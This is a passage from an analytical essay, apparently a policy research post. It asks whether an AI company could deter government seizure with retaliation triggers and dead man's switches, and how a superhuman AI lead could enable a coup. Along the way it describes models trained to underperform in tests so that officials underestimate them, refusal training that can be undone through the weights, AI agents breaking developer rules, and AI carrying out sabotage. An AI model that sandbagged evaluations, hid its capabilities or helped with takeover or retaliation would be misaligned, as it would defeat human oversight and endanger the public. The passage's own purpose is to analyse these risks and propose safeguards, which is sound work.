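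Officials got all this without a raid, a warrant or an arrest. The firm kept its weights, owners and managers, so officials gained control without seizing the company. The concessions also reduced what they could still gain by taking it over (V in the earlier formula).

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after the government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Although it complied, OpenAI argued in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that this kind of approval shouldn't become the normal way to release models.

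The Fable 5 case is limited evidence about retaliation, though. Officials sent a letter, and Anthropic's own employees turned the models off. A firm that had decided to fight wouldn't do that, so officials would have to go to the cloud companies or enter the buildings. The case shows how much control a government can get over a company that obeys the law, but it gives no estimate of q for a company that doesn't.

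### What a raid can't undo

Arresting an engineer would not recall a file he has already sent abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with encryption software, whose export the United States restricted in the 1990s. The controls failed, partly because people could copy and share the software at almost no cost, and the government had largely dismantled them by 2000. Someone with a hidden copy of a model's weights could also copy and share it at almost no cost. Chip controls would keep him from training a successor, but not from publishing the weights.

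Some damage also takes time to appear. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who plant harmful code in the shared libraries that programmers build software from, where the effects may take weeks or months to show. If a firm had done something similar before the call on Friday, arresting everyone on Saturday wouldn't stop the damage. The state couldn't reliably stop it by giving in either, so this kind of harm is a poor basis for a bargain.

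A dead man's switch makes acting first harder, because the raid itself can set it off. If the retaliation begins when executives stop checking in, the state has to find the switch before it arrests them, or persuade one of them to keep checking in. An executive might agree, since the choice would be between immunity and a long prison sentence. But the state would need to know that the switch existed and which person to ask.

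### How many triggers, and how many people

A firm could still be able to retaliate after a raid if it had several triggers, any one of which could start the retaliation. Suppose there are five, and a search has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each. The agents would find all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so they would miss at least one about 41 percent of the time.

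This helps the firm only if one surviving trigger can do all the damage. If five triggers each control a fifth of the damage, the search leaves a tenth of it on average, as it would with any number of triggers that split the damage equally. In the earlier example, the search reduces the expected damage from 300 to 30.

Triggers also need people to build and maintain them. If 20 employees know of the plan, as in the earlier example, and each has a 5 percent chance of informing the state in a year, the probability that the plan stays secret for that year is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The table combines the two calculations, assuming that each trigger needs four people who know of the plan and that a single informer lets the state stop all the retaliation.

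| Triggers | People who know | Plan stays secret for a year | Search misses at least one trigger | Retaliation survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 81% | 10% | 8% |
| 3 | 12 | 54% | 27% | 15% |
| 5 | 20 | 36% | 41% | 15% |
| 10 | 40 | 13% | 65% | 8% |

Extra triggers make it harder for a search to stop the retaliation, but they also require more people, who may expose it. The firm does best with three to five triggers, and with ten it is no better off than with one. Even with the best number, the state has about an 85 percent chance of stopping the retaliation, well above the 60 percent assumed earlier. At those odds, alarmed officials who expected to gain 150 from a seizure would go ahead unless the threatened damage exceeded about 1,000, even if they were sure the firm would try to retaliate.

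Both calculations assume independence, meaning that finding one trigger doesn't help the agents find another and that one person's decision to inform doesn't affect anyone else's. Neither assumption is realistic. One team would probably design all the triggers, so finding the first could lead to the rest. In the extreme case, the agents would find either all five or none, and the probability of finding all five would be 0.9.

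Insiders' decisions to inform are also connected, but this may help the firm. If it chose people who trusted one another and shared a cause, they might all keep quiet, and in the extreme case the plan would stay secret 95 percent of the time. The firm's best arrangement combines a group that loyal with five unrelated triggers, which gives the retaliation a 39 percent chance of surviving. The expected damage is then about 117, still below the state's gain of 150. That result could reverse if the threat were much larger or the state wanted the company less.

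### Preparation that invites a raid

The firm needs time to build its triggers, and the state has a reason to act before it finishes, because a firm with one trigger is easier to disarm than a firm with four. An official who learns that work has started may therefore decide to seize the company immediately, even if he had no plan to do so before. The firm can foresee this and may be tempted to use the triggers it has before it loses them. Schelling described the same problem with an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he fears that the other is about to.

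It is difficult for a company with public shareholders to hide preparations for retaliation. Anthropic's prospectus has more than 90 pages of risk factors, according to NDTV Profit. A device that could erase the company's main asset should be listed there, and leaving it out would probably be securities fraud. Auditors, insurers and cloud providers would each see part of the preparations.

A small group inside the firm could still prepare to retaliate without telling the board, the auditors or most of their colleagues. The state would be least likely to stop the retaliation in that case. But the preparations could not deter the state until the group announced its threat.

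### What holds the state back

The state has superior force but may not use it. Courts are one thing that can restrain it, though they can be too slow. A judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic about four weeks after Hegseth announced it. The Fable 5 order lasted only eighteen days, so a short order can end before a court would block it.

Investors can react faster. As of September 30, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A government that seized the company would have to pay those bills or leave its suppliers, some of the largest companies in the country, without the money they expected. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted a quick end to the Fable 5 dispute partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

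Financial markets also restrain the firm. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk that officials would turn its models off again, could have hindered Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government could take similar actions again (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading labs commercially fragile because they depend on market confidence to fund their spending. If investors sell when a firm threatens the government, the threat harms the firm before any government agents arrive.

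Public opinion could push the state toward seizure or away from it. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to take the companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare" instead of a bailout. The R Street Institute has argued the opposite. Neither position is much evidence of what voters think, but there are signs that the industry can't count on their sympathy. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in four months, among supporters of both parties.

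Allied governments have a more direct interest, since their own agencies and companies use American models. During the suspension, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. The Center for European Policy Analysis argued that the order hurt the defenders of computer networks, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it access to GPS.

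It isn't clear whether any of this shortened the suspension. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited the work his department had done with Anthropic. Redwood Research also lists cases in which the US government overrode its allies, such as when it used secondary sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

These restraints would protect a firm that had done nothing wrong much better than one that had threatened to attack. French officials who objected to losing Fable 5 would probably want the company disarmed if its agents might be inside French hospitals' networks. Investors who fear an arbitrary seizure would also fear a company that might destroy itself. The threat would therefore weaken the restraints while the government was deciding whether to strike first.

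## Would a lead in superhuman AI overturn the state's advantage?

The state wins in most of the cases so far because the firm can't defend its buildings and competitors sell models nearly as good. Superhuman AI, meaning systems that outperform the best human experts at almost everything, could change both conditions if one company got it well before anyone else. That company might threaten damage that the state could neither prevent nor repair.

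### From a lead of months to a lead of years

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and repair flaws fast enough, and she expects auditors, police forces and armies to need it too. This dependence is less dangerous while several companies sell models of similar quality, but one company might pull far ahead once AI systems do most AI research.

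Suppose AI makes this research ten times faster, and the leading company reaches that point in January and its closest rival in May. In those four months the leader makes progress that would have taken forty months at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, but measured at the old pace it is still more than three years behind. The gap in calendar time is still four months.

The example assumes that the speedup arrives all at once and that the rival can't steal or copy the leader's work. A gradual speedup would produce a smaller gap, and Cotra says the outcome depends heavily on how fast the speedup happens. If a large gap did open, she thinks the leader could sell AI to the police and the military while training it to be loyal to the company. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and develop weapons that threatened the US military.

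*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought, describes how a small group with exclusive access to superhuman AI could take over a country. The group could hack autonomous weapons that the army had already deployed, or secretly build its own. It wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. The report stresses that this would require AI far more capable than today's.

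In one of the report's scenarios, a company automates its research, replaces its staff and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make thousands of tiny drones, uses them against key officials and declares himself acting head of state, all without making a threat. A company this powerful would have little need for deterrence. Deterrence is more useful to a company that could cause terrible damage but would still lose to the government.

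An AI workforce would also reduce the human obstacles to retaliation. In the earlier example, twenty employees knew about the plan, and there was a 64 percent chance that at least one would inform the authorities within a year. If AI did the work and only two people knew, the chance would be about 10 percent.

### What the firm would need

Cotra's and Forethought's arguments suggest five conditions for a company to deter its own government, though neither asks when a company could do this. A firm that threatened to withdraw the AI the state relies on, or turn it against the state, would need to meet different conditions from one that threatened to use its own weapons.

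| Condition | What it means | Threat to withdraw or turn the state's AI | Threat of armed force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large lead | No rival's AI can defend against the firm's | Needed | Needed |
| Exclusive access | Nobody outside the firm can run its best systems independently | Needed | Needed |
| Secrecy | Officials learn how strong the firm is too late to act | Needed if the AI it sells has hidden loyalties | Needed until the weapons are ready |
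| State dependence | The police, army or public services can't work without the firm's AI | Needed | Not needed |
| Time to build | The firm has long enough to turn designs into machines | Not needed | Needed |

As with a hidden trigger, the firm would have to conceal its strength while it prepared and then reveal it. Officials who found out before it did could act first.

A large lead could change the numbers in the earlier formula, in which the state seizes the firm when V + H − k > p(1 − q)D. Alarmed officials expected to gain 150 from a seizure. Suppose superhuman AI raises the threatened damage, D, to 3,000 and cuts the state's chance of disabling the retaliation, q, to 0.1. The threat then deters officials if they think there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the firm will carry it out. But officials would also be much more eager to remove such a firm. If the value of removing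 it, H, rises from 60 to 2,000, the threshold rises to 77 percent. A larger lead therefore makes the threat more effective only if the damage the firm can do grows faster than the value officials place on removing it.

### How large the leads are

The lag between open-weight and closed models gives a rough idea of how long a new capability stays exclusive to the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

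AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as a model from the previous November. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it seemed to be narrowing.

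The cyber gap between open and closed models may since have stopped narrowing. An October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, though Epoch's measure differs from AISI's. AISI had warned that its result might not predict how quickly open models would match the latest jumps in closed models' abilities. The Decoder reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested the open model Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. The gap may therefore be largest in the skills a firm threatening retaliation would use.

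A steady gap in months offers limited reassurance, because Cotra's argument doesn't require that gap to grow. If four months of progress equals 8 points on Epoch's index now, it would equal 80 points if progress were ten times faster. The warning sign would be a gap that grows in points, even if it stays the same in months.

Cotra estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other in AI capability over the last couple of years. The jump in cyber capability that AISI saw in April came from Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same time. A government threatened by one could probably turn to the other.

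These comparisons leave out models that only their developers can use. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported warnings from more than two dozen sources that AI's power was growing faster than humans' ability to control it. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI are far more capable than the public ones. Since both companies seem to have such models, neither is obviously the sole leader, but no public comparison of them exists.

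### Who can use the strongest models

One company having exclusive access to superhuman AI has become more likely during 2026, partly because of safety concerns. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. A company that kept its models internal could end up with exclusive access without having wanted power over the government.

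In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, mainly from the AI-testing organization Apollo Research, expected something similar for commercial reasons. They thought companies might increasingly keep their best systems to themselves, and never release some of them, because the systems could speed up their own research without helping competitors.

The US government has mostly kept its own access to advanced AI models while restricting other people's. In June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for federal officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access*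 (Constantin 2026). A firm that needs Washington's approval for its customers can hardly keep the model from Washington. But the June process applies before a public release, so a company that never released a model might never go through it.

Allied governments have less access. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give their new models to Britain's AISI for testing. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year, so at least OpenAI's refusal was not permanent.

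### What officials would know

Officials still depend heavily on what the companies choose to tell them. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate AI policy, and its recommendations are due by early February 2027. The force's head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, wants the government to be informed at "each step", and the force is considering making companies report harmful incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Officials would learn about accidents from these reports, but a company could quietly gain a large lead without having an accident to report.

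Outside assessors will see more of OpenAI's work under agreements it signed on November 16 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four firms will examine its models during training and internal use. They can get unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, and can talk to researchers, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says this also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

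Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but noted that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused.

Leaks and spies make secrecy even harder. Mills's sources were willing to discuss their employers' unreleased models with a journalist. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that in October the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The case is unproven, and Clayton didn't say that a foreign state was involved.

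All of these would matter less in a company that had replaced its researchers with AI. Forethought points out that such a company could develop stronger models without telling anyone, and could instruct them to underperform in tests. Officials would then underestimate the model the chief executive was using.

### Dependence and physical power

The state doesn't yet depend on a single firm. The Pentagon took 220 days to stop using Claude, but it had other suppliers almost immediately. The state will probably come to depend more on AI in general, but a threat from one supplier becomes more serious only if the others can no longer do the same work. In April, Mythos Preview was briefly close to having no substitute, before OpenAI's later models caught up.

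Physical power is the condition furthest from being met. No frontier AI firm has announced weapons that it could use to resist the police, let alone the army. Elon Musk's companies come closest to having the necessary industry, since they make rockets, satellites and humanoid robots as well as AI models. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. But robots still need major advances before they can match people at most physical work.

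A large lead in AI wouldn't speed up construction as much as research. Suppose a weapon takes two years to design and its factory takes another year to build. If AI makes research ten times faster, the design takes about ten weeks, but the factory still takes a year unless robots speed up construction too. The firm would have to keep the purpose of a large building site secret for that year. A smaller weapon made in an existing factory would be easier to hide.

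The firm's computers would be hard to protect while it waited. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centers against hypersonic missiles. Burying them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The American government wouldn't need missiles, since it could have the power cut off.

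### Why threats of sabotage work better between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter one another from seizing control of superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the data company Scale AI.

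The paper argues that a state can't tolerate a rival's bid for dominance, whether or not it succeeds. If the rival keeps control of a superhuman system, it can dictate terms to everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI threatens everyone. Other states would therefore respond in stages, perhaps starting with spying, then moving to covert disruption of training, open cyberattacks on data centers and finally bombing. Each side would make these steps clear in advance so that the other wouldn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. The paper also recommends building data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that ordinary commercial AI doesn't become a target.

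This is similar to Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage" world, which they doubted would be stable even between states. A firm would be in a much weaker position than a state. If the United States sabotaged China's leading AI project, China would still have its territory, army and nuclear weapons. An AI firm could lose everything in a single week, and its government can start with steps that no foreign state can take, such as issuing a warrant or sending a letter like the one that got Fable 5 switched off.

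The threat of sabotage is believable partly because it is limited to the AI project. The only similar threat a firm could make is to ruin its own model after a seizure. In the earlier example, that threat deterred the government only if officials thought the attempt was more than 90 percent likely to succeed. To make a larger threat, the firm would have to threaten harm to the public.

Foreign states might also act against the firm. If Beijing would sabotage an American government project that was close to superhuman AI, it would have much the same reason to sabotage a private one. It might worry even more about a company that Washington couldn't control, since no government could make that company keep an agreement. The firm would then have to deter at least two states, and threatening one would alarm the other.

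However, foreign pressure could also make the firm less attractive to seize, without the firm making any threat. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a Manhattan Project for superhuman AI would provoke Chinese countermeasures, and a seizure could look like the start of one. If officials thought there was a 30 percent chance that China would ruin the lab after they took it over, its expected value to them would fall by 30 percent.

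### Would the firm's AI carry out the retaliation?

A company that relied on AI to retaliate would need the AI to comply. Disrupting public services is a crime whoever does it, so a model that reliably obeyed the law would refuse. It would refuse even if the seizure was illegal, since that wouldn't make it legal for the company to attack a payment system.

It is less clear whether a model would refuse to delete the weights, because the law against destroying property to prevent a seizure covers only lawful seizures. A model that thought the seizure was unlawful might agree. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when different authorities disagree about the law, and a contested seizure could easily become such a crisis. In 1952 the steelmakers waited nearly eight weeks for the courts to decide whether the seizure of their mills was lawful, but an AI would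 have to decide within hours.

Replacing employees with AI could also make unanimous cooperation more likely. If four employees each have an independent 50 percent chance of carrying out the retaliation, the chance that all four do so is one in sixteen. Four copies of the same model would probably all make the same choice, so the chance could be close to one in two. But using AI would also make informing more reliable. Forethought suggests training AI systems to alert independent outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup, and a model trained this way might report the plan at the first request.

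The firm could try to train away the model's refusals. Forethought notes that AI companies keep versions of their models with few safeguards for staff to use, and AISI says that anyone with access to a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The firm has the weights, so training the model to obey the law would restrain the firm only if someone could stop its leaders from retraining the model.

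Current models also break rules their developers want them to follow. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests, according to MeriTalk. California has sued OpenAI over what it says were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face attack, IT Pro reports. Officials therefore couldn't be sure that a model meant to obey the law would refuse to retaliate, and the firm couldn't be sure that a model willing to retaliate would stop when told.

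### Safeguards

Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally. This would end exclusive access and make a secret lead much harder to keep, because the government could buy the firm's best model and use it to defend itself. It would also prevent a company from using a model it considered too dangerous to sell. This might slow research, though some of the worried employees would welcome the slowdown.

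A government that bought the model would also need enough computing power to match the firm, because a company with a hundred times as many computers could run a hundred times as many copies. Anthropic promised the government some computing power for research in the Fable 5 settlement.

The bigger problem is that anyone could buy the model, including criminals and hostile states. Forethought therefore prefers to limit the most dangerous capabilities to several trusted groups. Defenders of critical systems would get cyber capabilities first, and multiple government bodies would oversee military ones. Limited access seems the better rule for cyber capabilities because it gives defenders time to repair their systems. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could give agencies information about their internal models in return for energy and better security.

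Sharing access to AI only with the White House would create a different danger, a coup from within the government. Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and company executives the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. It wants legislators, courts and independent auditors to have oversight as well. It also advises against a single national AI project unless other risks make one necessary, and prefers partnerships with private companies to nationalization. Fear that a firm will become too powerful is therefore a reason to spread access to AI, but not necessarily a reason to seize the firm.

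Cotra's other proposal is to require companies to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. Cotra says both proposals need a third party to check compliance. For this, Forethought suggests that different teams control different stages of development, several people review all the code, and auditors examine the training data and the model's internal workings. The company would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later checks could detect changes.

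In OpenAI's new assessments, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that a chief executive had trained to serve him over the law might pass, because it would be doing what its developer intended. The government would need assessors to test whom the model obeys when the company's orders conflict with the law.

Using several suppliers is the simplest protection against dependence. Forethought recommends that armies get AI from multiple independent projects, so that no company can disable or control most of their systems. Three contractors that all built their products with one lab's AI would not be fully independent, because they could share its hidden flaws. Cotra doubts that governments can keep several companies equally advanced, and warns that a close race leaves each of them less time for safety. Buying from several companies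 is easier than maintaining that balance, at least while their capabilities remain close. The Pentagon already buys from several, though it has reduced the number by excluding Anthropic.
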